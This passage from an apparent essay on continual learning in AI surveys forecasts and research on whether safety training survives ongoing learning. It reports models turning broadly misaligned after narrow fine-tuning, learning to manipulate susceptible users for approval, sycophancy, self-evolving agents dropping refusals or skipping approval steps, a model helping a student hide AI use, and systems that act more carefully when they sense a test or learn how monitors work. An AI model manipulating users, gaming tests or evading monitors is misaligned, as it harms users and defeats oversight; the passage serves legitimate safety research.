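By June 2026 Patel's own argument also depended on how much a model learns from each example. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes a trade-off between two ways of storing a lesson. A model learns quickly from text in its context window, but it must keep intermediate results for that text, which take up a lot of memory. In Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, they take about 320 kilobytes per token, so a million tokens would need roughly 320 gigabytes. The finished weights of the same model hold only about 0.075 bits for each token of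 its training data, around 35 million times less. Weights are compact, but changing them usefully takes far more examples than one customer provides. Cursor's autocomplete model can learn from live use because it handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns the same thing from all of them, namely which edits people accept.

Patel thinks a technique called on-policy self-distillation might combine the two. The model attempts a task without the context it built up in an earlier session. Training then adjusts the weights so that its prediction for each token moves towards the one it would have made with that context. No one has to score the finished work, and the model gets feedback on every token instead of once per task. Patel presents this as one of several promising ideas. He suggests that by the end of 2027, a person could work alongside an AI for a week and give it a thumbs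 up, and the underlying model would then absorb what the AI had learned.

Patel still stood by his saxophone analogy in August 2026. His *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* maintains that AI cannot do whole jobs as well as people do if it can carry only written files from one session to the next.

### Economic value

The claim that continual learning is necessary combines at least three claims, and the evidence differs for each. The weakest concerns economic value. Patel argued in December 2025 that AI companies' revenue would be about 10,000 times higher if their models could do what knowledge workers do. However, according to Amodei, Anthropic's revenue rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, and its models' weights were frozen throughout. Low revenue is poor evidence that continual learning is indispensable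 when revenue has grown about tenfold a year without it. Amodei expects existing methods to be enough for trillions of dollars in revenue.

Revenue measures what customers will pay, which may differ from what they gain. Patel reminded Amodei of a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI tools but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that the benefit inside Anthropic was unmistakable, and estimated the total speed-up from coding models at 15% to 20%, up from 5% six months earlier. Those are one executive's estimates of his own company's product, but the increase he described is consistent with later progress. By December 2026, agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

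Those agents could usually draw on the project's code and on notes from earlier sessions, so their success is partly evidence that text-based learning works. It is little evidence that they learned anything during the task, because, as Byrnes argues, a person who had read two billion lines of code could do an eight-hour programming task by recombining familiar pieces. The agents' record is therefore strong evidence against the idea that AI needs weight-based learning to be worth a lot of money. Whether an AI could replace an employee whose value comes from two years with the same clients is still an open question, because a day-long task hardly tests that.

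### AI research

A stronger version of the claim is that AI cannot automate AI research without continual learning. If it could, automated researchers might soon develop continual learning themselves. Patel finds this very implausible. People have looked for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and he doubts that a system without a child's ability to learn would find it.

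Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people. He bases this partly on a comparison with the human brain, which he estimates performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. He expected developers to soon use 10²⁷ operations for a single training run, more than 3,000 times as many. If a model could learn as much as a person from the same amount of computation, a run of that size would immediately produce something vastly superhuman. He infers that human-like efficiency is either still some way off or will need much more computation than a brain uses.

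The commenter who debated Byrnes gives another reason to think frozen models could make a lot of progress in AI research. The field already has well-developed concepts, and many improvements come from applying them carefully, so a researcher rarely has to invent the equivalent of linear algebra. Many experiments also give a numerical result within hours or days, which suits a model that can try things repeatedly but retains little. Deciding which line of work will matter in two years is a different skill, and feedback on it comes slowly. Amodei's rising estimates show that models with frozen weights can speed up research that people direct. Greenblatt and Patel dispute whether such models could direct it themselves.

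### The most capable systems

The strongest claim is that the most capable AI systems, which go beyond what people know, will have to learn by updating their weights. In March 2026 Byrnes could still cite mathematicians who thought that language models, despite their achievements, had not produced useful new ways of framing problems. That September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point at which the smooth solution breaks down, in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The work took 88 hours and about 10,000 agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026).

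The proof's implications for continual learning depend on what the system retained as it worked. Thousands of agents could have passed partial results to one another as text, giving the group a memory that lasted for days even if each agent forgot everything. An internal system might also have trained on its own partial results, even though released models have frozen weights. We can't tell from the proof alone whether the weights changed. If they stayed fixed, the system solved a problem that people had failed to solve for generations without weight-based learning, so difficulty alone does not make such learning necessary. If the weights changed, the proof would be evidence that sufficiently hard problems do require it.

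Even a proof by a model with fixed weights would not refute Byrnes's central prediction. He was thinking of geniuses who are sealed off for 100 years and emerge with entirely new sciences. The ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours each, or about 100 years in total, but they worked in parallel, and Byrnes is concerned with ideas that build on one another in sequence. The Navier–Stokes question also uses concepts that mathematicians have written about at length, so a model could have learned them all in training. A better test would use a field that was absent from the training data.

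Patel suggests that frozen models may also struggle with tasks that can't be repeated. Developers can run a programming task a thousand times from the same starting point and reinforce whatever worked, but they can't rerun an election, a court case or the founding of a company, and the result may take years to arrive. To surpass people at such things, a system must learn a lot from a few unrepeatable experiences, unless skills it practised elsewhere carry over. The companies are betting that they will. Patel calls this an open empirical question, and success in mathematics can't settle it, because a computer can check proofs as often as anyone likes.

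### Forecasts

Published forecasts range from 2026 to the mid-2030s, partly because they concern different achievements.

| Forecaster | Made in | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI that learns any white-collar job as well as a person does | Even odds by 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | June 2025 | The same | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
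| Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI | October 2025 | Agents without their current weaknesses, including the lack of continual learning | About a decade |
| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Perhaps another 5 to 10 years |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | December 2025 | A "satisfying" solution | 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | A single model that learns on the job | Good chance within one to two years |

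Kokotajlo and Patel disagree mainly about AI research. Kokotajlo expects AI to speed up research so much that an advance that feels like it belongs in 2032 arrives in 2028. He describes a clumsy intermediate stage in early 2027, when developers fine-tune their models every week and then every day, on more and more data from real work. Cursor's five-hour cycle already resembles this, but only for one coding model with a narrow purpose.

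The date in Douglas's forecast has almost passed. The year brought dreaming and Cursor's retraining, but no publicly known frontier model learns by updating its weights during use, so the forecast is correct only if better notes count as satisfying. Mowshowitz predicted in February 2026 that notes and context would be good enough and that this would be clear within the year, but it was not clear to Patel in August. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, sets a much higher standard. He told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it faced, and learn the lesson without overwriting old ones.

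A small 2026 survey of AI safety researchers found a similar spread. Its organisers were writing a series of essays on continual learning, and they asked for forecasts, ratings and reactions to excerpts from the drafts. Ten people replied, but one did not want their answers published. The other nine included staff at Redwood Research and at METR, which evaluates AI models, as well as doctoral students and four people who stayed anonymous. Every question was optional, and the organisers described the survey as fairly low-effort. People who agree to comment on essays about the risks of continual learning probably take the subject more seriously than most, and the drafts may have influenced their answers.

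Five of the seven who answered gave less than a 50% chance that continually learning agents would be widespread within three years, and three of them gave less than 30%. One respondent gave 40%, but would have given 65% for working prototypes that were not widely used because of cost, reliability or security. Another expected it to take 10 to 15 years.

The survey also asked about the first transformative AI, which it defined as AI that can autonomously do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of all wages. Four of six respondents thought this AI would more likely than not be a continual learner, and three of them put the chance above 70%. The two sets of answers are compatible if transformative AI is more than three years away, or if it arrives sooner but is not yet widespread.

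With only seven answers, one person changing sides moves the result by 14 percentage points, so the survey cannot show what safety researchers in general believe. The disagreement among respondents is more informative, with the highest and lowest answers 70 percentage points apart on each of the three forecasting questions. Some of that gap may again come from the definition, which referred to lasting updates during deployment. Two respondents thought it required changes to the weights, while another suggested that AI companies' internal agents, which share code and skill files, might already be much closer to continual learning than the drafts assumed.

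## Does safety training last when a model keeps learning?

Safety training often weakens when a model later trains on something else, even if the new material is harmless. Several methods largely prevent this in small experiments, but they can make the model refuse harmless requests, or they require new tests after every change. The experiments resemble continual learning to different degrees. In the simplest, researchers retrain a model once on a narrow set of examples. In others, they train it several times in a row, or an agent revises its own weights, notes or tools. No experiment followed a leading model through months of weight changes in ordinary use.

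### One round of training on bad examples

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including claims that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of such questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The effect did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the code alone did not cause it. Broadly harmful behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples is now called emergent misalignment.

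Other researchers have reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), it appears in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and even a rank-1 LoRA update, the smallest possible, can produce it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The model's score on MASK, an honesty test, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

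The same researchers then tried to repair the model by steering it, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations while it runs. They used a pattern associated with honesty, taken from the model before the bad training. Two versions of the method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above its starting level, but 24.2% and 20.8% of the answers were still misaligned.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in the training process, the original model and the data (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*). They varied the training schedule but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. The original model's activations on a question partly predicted how well aligned its answer would be after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also shifted activations in similar ways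 on the training examples and on unrelated questions. These results suggest that learning a narrow bad behavior and becoming broadly misaligned involve overlapping changes inside the model, and that some of the misalignment may be predictable before fine-tuning starts.

It may be possible to teach a model a narrow task without also making it broadly misaligned. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* summarises 2026 work by Soligo and colleagues, who looked for ways to do this by adding a training penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

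These experiments show that training a model in one area can change its behaviour in areas where nobody intended a change. They can't show how often a model that keeps learning would pick up such changes from ordinary use. Betley and colleagues chose thousands of examples that were all bad in the same way, while a year of real work would mix good and bad examples, and the good ones might cancel some of the harm. The experiments also used a single round of training, so they can't show whether a small amount every day has the same effect as a large amount at once.

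A fine-tuning dataset also stays the same however the model behaves, whereas a system that learns during use affects the data it learns from next. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that gradual, cumulative learning only adds opportunities for failure, but it also gives the system more chances to be corrected when users complain. Users may not notice insecure code, though, because it usually runs well.

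### Learning from approval

A system that learns in use would probably learn a lot from whether people like its answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) studied this by using simulated users' approval as the reward in reinforcement learning. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users, for example by encouraging a recovering addict to take drugs. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, a model could learn to recognise them and manipulate only them, so a test with typical users would have missed the problem.

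A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their bad ideas. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release specifically measured sycophancy.

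In another episode, OpenAI rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational personality, and the model became more inclined to mention goblins. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat this as cross-contamination, in which a change to one tendency alters another that seems unrelated. A slightly greater willingness to hide mistakes might spread in the same way and go unnoticed for much longer than mentions of goblins.

OpenAI ran the training itself in both of its cases and could return to an earlier checkpoint. These cases are better evidence of what models learn from approval than of what happens when nobody pauses to inspect the result. Cursor's coding model, which learned to ask questions to avoid penalties, came closer to that situation, but Cursor's monitoring caught the problem.

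### Several rounds of training in a row

Emergent misalignment requires bad examples, but a model can also lose some of its caution when trained only on harmless ones. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in sequence: completing Python code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and the researchers tried all six orders. After each stage, they gave the models 240 harmful requests and counted how often the models complied.

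Both models ended up less safe than they started, whatever the order of the tasks. On average, compliance rose from 52.1% to 68.7% in Mistral, which was already permissive, and from 5.8% to 33.5% in Llama. Order mattered a great deal. Science questions raised Llama's compliance only to 10.4% when they came first, but its compliance averaged 47.7% at the end of the sequences in which they came last. Testing each training set by itself would have missed this effect. In one sequence, safety partly recovered during the last task, when Mistral's compliance fell from 72.9% to 57.9%, which was still above its starting level.

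Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then tested two ways of protecting the models. Both use 500 safety examples, which the researchers mixed into the training for every task. Of these, 350 are harmful requests and 150 are harmless ones. The training minimises a total error:

*L* = CE(task) + *β* · CE(safety examples) + *α* · MSE(safety examples)

CE, or cross-entropy, measures how far the model's predictions are from a given text. With *β* = 1 and *α* = 0, the model trains on good replies to the safety examples, which is a form of replay. MSE is the mean squared difference between the raw scores that the current and original models assign to each possible next token. With *β* = 0 and *α* = 1, the model is instead trained to keep its predictions close to the original ones, a method called distillation. With both set to 1, training combines replay and distillation.

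The table shows average results for the three task orders in which the researchers compared all the methods. The harmless requests sound dangerous, so a cautious model may wrongly refuse them.

| Training | Mistral complies with harmful requests | Mistral refuses harmless requests | Llama complies with harmful requests | Llama refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
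| Three tasks, no protection | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Without protection, the models became more willing to comply with any request, harmful or not. This looks more like a loss of caution than the hostile attitudes that Betley and colleagues found. Replay made both models much safer than they were originally, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the harmless requests. Distillation kept each model close to its original behaviour, so Mistral still complied with about half of the harmful requests. The models learned the three tasks about equally well with every method, so a developer who measured only task scores would have missed both the loss of safety and the excess caution.

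Distillation is the more interesting result for a model that has already been tested, because it pulls the model back towards the tested version. It comes close to a bounded update, although it penalises distance from that version instead of setting a limit. Its protection may also depend on the 500 examples, which concern harmful requests and so may do little to preserve honesty with users or restraint in the use of tools. Three rounds is also very few for a system that updates several times a day.

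Another way to protect safety training is to leave out the examples most likely to damage it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that examples with large gradients, which change the weights most, tend to reverse safety training. When the researchers trained on examples with moderate gradients instead, Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests 5.6 times less often than after ordinary training, with little loss of general performance. They also tested elastic weight consolidation, a standard remedy for catastrophic forgetting that protects the weights most important to earlier tasks. It made little difference to safety on Llama-3.1, which complied with 40.2% of harmful requests, compared with 44.2% after ordinary training. Methods that preserve a model's skills may therefore not keep it refusing harmful requests.

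### Agents that train themselves

People chose the training data in those experiments, whereas a model in self-training produces its own. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it misevolution when an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to harmful behaviour. They separately tested changes to the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

Absolute Zero is one example of a method that updates a model's weights. The model invents programming problems, solves them, and learns from solutions that a computer has checked. The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, but every model tested became less safe. Safety declined gradually over one run of 200 training steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Some of the starting models were base models, which would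 have had little safety training to lose, so these results are better evidence that this method reduces safety than of how well a finished assistant's safety training lasts.

SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising tasks of increasing difficulty, gives clearer evidence. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before self-training, but afterwards it carried out such instructions and clicked on the sites.

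Self-training can damage ordinary skills too. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of on-policy self-distillation, which Patel hopes will let models learn on the job. Another model draws written lessons from the agent's past web research. A student copy of the agent then attempts tasks without the lessons, and a teacher copy with the lessons in its context corrects each step. One round worked well, but performance collapsed when the researchers repeated the cycle, with each trained student becoming the next teacher.

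One cause was that the teacher saw all the lessons at every step, including advice about how to finish. After three cycles, agents trained this way answered without looking anything up 63.82% of the time. When the teacher saw only the lessons relevant to the current step, the agents never did this. The researchers got stable gains over several cycles by combining that change with two others: using general principles instead of details from particular tasks, and having the teacher complete whole tasks, then training the student only on the successful ones. They did not test safety, but their results show that one successful cycle is poor evidence that the next will succeed, and that decline is not inevitable.

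*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a June 2026 survey, is more pessimistic about protection. It argues that defences such as mixing safety examples into the training assume a single round with a fixed dataset. If the harmful influence is in the feedback an agent receives, the agent will keep generating new training data that brings the harm back. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results do not contradict this. Their protection held against accidental loss, but their tasks contained no such influence, whereas the survey is concerned with an attacker who can bias how an agent judges its own work. These experiments do not show that repeating the safety examples at every round would be enough against such an attacker.

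### Agents that change their notes, tools and workflows

An agent can become less safe while its weights stay fixed. In Shao and colleagues' main test of memory, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 programming problems over three rounds and saved the strategies that succeeded. With these strategies in its context window, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%, and wrote harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%. The strategies may not explain the whole change, because the added text also lengthened the prompt and told the agent to learn from past successes. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9%.

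In another test, researchers gave leading models records of which actions had earned high ratings in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In an average of 71.8% of cases, the models chose an action that matched past success but harmed the user or the business. They never did so without the records. In one case, a medical assistant suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so the figure measures how strongly models follow misleading records, not how often such records would arise.

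They also let a customer service agent build up its own memory over 100 rounds. It behaved safely until about round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds produce high ratings. A single episode was enough to cause the collapse, whereas the weight changes in Absolute Zero reduced safety gradually. Regular small tests might detect a gradual decline early but miss a sudden one.

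Evidence of lasting change is more mixed for tools and workflows. When agents wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one, the outcome was unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average across eight models. For instance, a tool that unpacked files safely from a trusted archive might let a malicious archive overwrite files elsewhere. The 65.5% figure has no earlier measurement to compare it with, so it mostly shows that the models write careless code and then reuse it. For workflows, a program called AFlow improved the steps an agent followed to write code. After 20 rounds of optimisation for programming performance, the refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The best workflow asked the same model for three answers and combined them. Combining them tended to favour the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful.

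*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison between agents that learn and agents that do not. Its personal assistant had access to 89 files about a fictional person's email, money, health and daily life. One copy could revise its instructions, memory procedures or tools after each task, and the other could not. The study used Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Nobody attacked the assistants or asked them to weaken their safeguards.

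The researchers searched for test sequences that only the learning agents would fail. In the sequences they selected, the learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the others failed none, a contrast that is misleading by itself because of how the tests were chosen. Across all the test versions tried during the search, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the others failed 833 (24%). That is a more believable estimate of the difference, although the search affected these tests too. In the selected sequences, the learning agents also completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for the others. Many failures came from applying a sensible habit too widely. For example, one agent rewrote a tool so that it would hide private details only on request.

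A monitor that read Kimi's reasoning prevented 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those that came from tools, because the agent's reasoning could look harmless even when the tool caused harm.

Errors in saved skills can also multiply. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) points out that an agent sees its existing skills when it writes new ones. If it saves a website-publishing procedure that skips the request for approval, it may copy the omission into later procedures for sending invoices and deleting old accounts. Deleting the first procedure would then leave two faulty ones. The paper proposes a gate that keeps each new skill out of the agent's context until it has passed checks, with stricter checks before the agent can rely on it more fully. Even a skill that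 contains nothing malicious can cause trouble. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tests for this by taking skills that agents wrote after a success and reusing them on later tasks.

The best results for gates come from *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Language models with fixed weights repeatedly edited programs that decide whether an action is authorised. Each program began fully correct, and the models tried to make it more efficient. One way was to store an earlier permission and check it again only when its local record changed. This was safe until the researchers added a rule that let someone revoke a permission elsewhere without changing the local record. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 then allowed unauthorised actions, although all had passed every earlier test. The original programs still worked because they checked permission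 every time.

The outcome depended on how the system chose which program to run. In a further experiment with 48 editing histories, the system kept running unsafe programs in 22 when it chose by old test scores, even though a correct version was available in every case. When the researchers updated the scores using the new tests, all 48 ended with a program that passed. On separate tests with new combinations of events, five of the 48 programs were not fully correct, and three of those allowed unauthorised actions.

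Failing a test also did not always stop an unsafe program. Under one rule, the current program kept running if it and all its proposed replacements failed. A safer rule, called validated rollback, returned to an earlier program that passed the current tests, or paused if there was none. In a larger study of 288 sets of matched histories, both full testing and validated rollback ended with fully correct programs and cut running costs by more than 43%, excluding the tests. Improvement and safety were compatible here, but the researchers could specify exactly which actions were permitted, which is much harder to do for honesty or good judgement.

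### Learning directly from conversations

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to describing an assistant whose weights change through ordinary use. The system serves a model to users and trains it in the background on their reactions. A judge model scores each reply as good, bad or neutral according to what the user does next. If the user also explains what was wrong, the judge turns the explanation into a hint, and training moves the model towards the answer it would have given with that hint. The system updates the weights after every 16 samples.

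The main experiment used simulated users, including a student who had the assistant do mathematics homework and did not want the result to look AI-written. The student objected to bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers. A model with 4 billion parameters learned to avoid these after an average of 19.2 sessions, even when the student's opening message did not mention the preference. The researchers present this as successful personalisation. A preference for plain text is harmless in itself, but this student wanted it to conceal the use of AI, and the model would have received the same reward if the reason had been innocent.

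In another version, the same model also served a simulated teaching assistant, who graded the homework, and a teacher, who commented on it. The model learned faster when it was shared, and met the student's wishes after 11.6 sessions. By then, it was helping one user hide something from the other two. The experiment measured how quickly the model satisfied each user, so it doesn't show whether the model became less honest in other ways or more willing to help with serious deception. Researchers could find out by running standard safety tests before and after such training, and again after hundreds of sessions.

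## What can tests show about a system that keeps changing?

A single test can show how a learning system behaves at one moment, and a series of tests can show how it is changing. Neither can rule out that the same system would behave worse after serving other customers or doing other tasks. In 2026, researchers repeatedly tested agents whose memories grew as they worked, and found that many became less safe or less reliable even though nobody attacked them. Developers can reduce the risk by testing each update before it takes effect, but this works much better for one shared model than for millions of personal memories.

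### How CodeBot outgrows its test

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines CodeBot, a coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. In tests before release, it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws and follows standard guidelines for secure code. These results could be out of date after six months of ordinary work. Security researchers discuss flaws with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting flaws. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have a good reason, such as testing their own company's defences. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it learns to give in when they object, which also helps the few who are lying about their reasons.

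An AI system's abilities can grow even when its weights stay fixed. In *MedEvoEval* (2026), an AI doctor worked through the same 500 simulated cases four times. It met the strictest standard of success in 9.2% of cases without a memory and in 34.2% on its third pass with one. Some of the gain may come from remembering particular cases, but testing the system with an empty memory would have missed the entire gain.

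Because CodeBot learns from its interactions, it can also learn from being tested. Chan warns in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that models may overfit to repeated tests, improving on the tests without improving elsewhere. CodeBot might also learn that formal, systematic questions tend to come from testers, and become more careful only when it gets such questions. Evaluators can avoid teaching it directly by testing a copy and then deleting it. But if the developer keeps only the updates that do well on a particular test, the surviving updates will increasingly suit that test, even if CodeBot never learns from the test itself.

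### What testers cannot easily recreate

Automated tools can put a model through thousands of invented situations before release. This is fairly easy when every conversation starts with an empty memory, but after months in one workplace, an assistant's answers may depend on a long chain of events. For example, it might stop asking for approval of small refunds because a manager complained about a delay in March, and by June extend the habit to large refunds. Testers could generate a memory with as many notes as a real one, but the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen argues that it would be much harder to invent months of events that believably cause one another. The model might also recognize a clumsy imitation as a test.

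Evaluators could instead copy the memories of real assistants at intervals and test the model with them, which would take a lot of computation and need the customers' permission. Or they could test the model without a memory and hope that the results carry over to assistants that have one. This is more likely if the memory is a short file of preferences than if it is a large store that the assistant consults before every decision.

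Learning after release also weakens data filtering, in which a developer removes dangerous material, such as detailed work on biological weapons, from pre-training text. Work by O'Brien and colleagues in 2025 suggested that filtering was the strongest defence then available against people who fine-tune a model for harmful purposes. A frozen model can look up some of the missing material, but it loses what it found when the session ends. A system that retains what it reads could build up the missing knowledge over many sessions. It could also learn how its developer's tests and monitors work, information the developer may also have filtered out for safety.

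A second filter could block such material during use, but an attacker could get around it by splitting the material into many small pieces that each look harmless. Filtering is easier with text-based learning, because the filter can check what the system has stored as well as what it has read.

### Trajectory evaluation

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should test how a system's behaviour develops over a course of experience, an approach called trajectory evaluation. They start from the system's internal state *z*, which includes its memories and weights. After each exchange, the system forms a new state from the old one, the input *x*, its own output *y* and any feedback *r*. In simplified notation, with *t* counting the exchanges and *U* standing for the system's learning method:

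*z*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*z*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *y*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

The system's output also affects its next input. A user who gets a poor answer may rephrase the question or give up, and an agent may choose its own next task. The system therefore partly determines what it will learn from.

A large model's state contains billions of numbers, and evaluators can learn nothing about its behaviour from most of them. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore suggest estimating a behavioural profile, a much shorter description of what the system can do and tends to do, much as psychologists describe people by their traits. A profile might cover how far ahead the system can plan, how much it could help with chemical synthesis, and how often it refuses harmful requests. It leaves out the particular facts the system knows and the permissions it has, which can matter just as much. An assistant that has memorised a password or gained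 access to a bank account can do more damage even if its profile has not changed.

Evaluators would measure these profiles in a sandbox, a controlled environment in which many copies of the system go through long series of tasks. In some runs, the tasks would follow a script. In others, simulated users would react to the system's answers, or the system would choose its own tasks. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause learning to test the system. The runs would show which profiles the system can reach and how often it reaches bad ones. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that a robot can score well by avoiding situations in which it would fail, so when the system chooses its own tasks, evaluators also need to record what it avoids.

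The same runs could train a monitor that forecasts behaviour. Each training example would combine a state, the interactions that followed and the profile that evaluators measured afterwards. After release, the monitor might estimate the chance that an assistant's refusal rate will fall below some limit within a month. Its estimates should be calibrated, so that about one in ten of the assistants given a 10% chance fall below the limit. Ordinary output filters would still catch plainly harmful text, but developers tune them on the released version, so they may miss new kinds of failure or detect them too late.

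Forecasting of this kind is at an early stage. In 2025 Bigelow and colleagues built a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates in its context window. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) is closer to the case of a system that learns by updating its weights. In that study, an AI reads a fine-tuning dataset and estimates the chance that training on it will make a given model worse in some way, such as more deceptive or more sycophantic. The AI's forecasts were well above chance but not yet reliable enough to decide which data to use. The AI could also read the whole dataset, whereas a monitor for a system that keeps learning would have to predict the data too.

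### Small differences and stable end states

Such forecasts assume that two systems with nearly the same state and nearly the same experience will behave in nearly the same way later. In a chaotic system they don't, because small differences grow exponentially. If δ(0) is the initial difference between two paths, then after *t* steps

‖δ(*t*)‖ ≈ ‖δ(0)‖ · exp(λ*t*)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive for a chaotic system. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives the consequence for prediction: a difference of size δ grows to size one after about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. Suppose λ is 0.1 per session, and evaluators can measure a system's state to within a thousandth of the difference that would matter. Their forecasts would hold for about 69 sessions. If they measured it a thousand times more precisely, the forecasts would hold for only about 138. Weather forecasters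 face the same difficulty, although they know the governing equations well.

Nobody knows whether learning systems behave like this over months, but there is some evidence from shorter periods. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt and followed the model's reasoning as it wrote. The reasoning paths stayed within a limited range but separated in sudden jumps. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, repeatedly fed a small model's output back to it for 30 steps. Two undisturbed runs of the same prompt ended, by chance, in different groups of similar texts about 35% of the time. An evaluator comparing two customers' assistants could easily mistake such differences for the effects of learning.

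The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are stable patterns of behaviour that different histories lead to. If every simulated history in a sandbox leads to the same harmless pattern, evaluators may miss a harmful one that other histories would reach. An assistant's memory could create such patterns, since old notes influence which notes it writes next. Users can strengthen them by rewarding the behaviour they have come to expect.

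Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found something similar within single conversations. They had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Each of the seven models settled into its own recognisable style, and did so again in much the same way when they repeated some debates with different random choices. This regularity should make a system easier to predict, but when the researchers paired different models, some shifted their partners' style towards their own. A sandbox with only one kind of simulated user could therefore miss patterns that appear with other partners.

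Showing that either obstacle exists is easier than showing that it doesn't. Two nearly identical histories that end very differently can demonstrate sensitivity, and a single history can reveal a new attractor. To rule either out, evaluators would need to know about every state the system could reach. Sampling can only put a limit on the risk. If 300 independent simulated histories all end well, evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such histories end badly. With a million users, that would still allow almost 10,000 bad outcomes. The 1% limit also holds only if the simulated users resemble the real ones, and it doesn't cover attackers, who look for rare histories on purpose.

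Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the objection that no general-purpose learning system can avoid both obstacles. They reply that only experiments can settle this, and that developers can choose learning methods that are easier to predict. For example, a contractive update rule brings two copies of a system closer together when both have the same experience, so early differences fade. Kaplanski's results support the idea that design matters. Inserting 400 tokens of text caused a lasting shift away from the loop's original pattern in about 36% of runs when the loop kept only its most recent 12,000 characters, while longer insertions did so in 75% to 80% of runs when it kept everything.

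### What trajectory tests found in 2026

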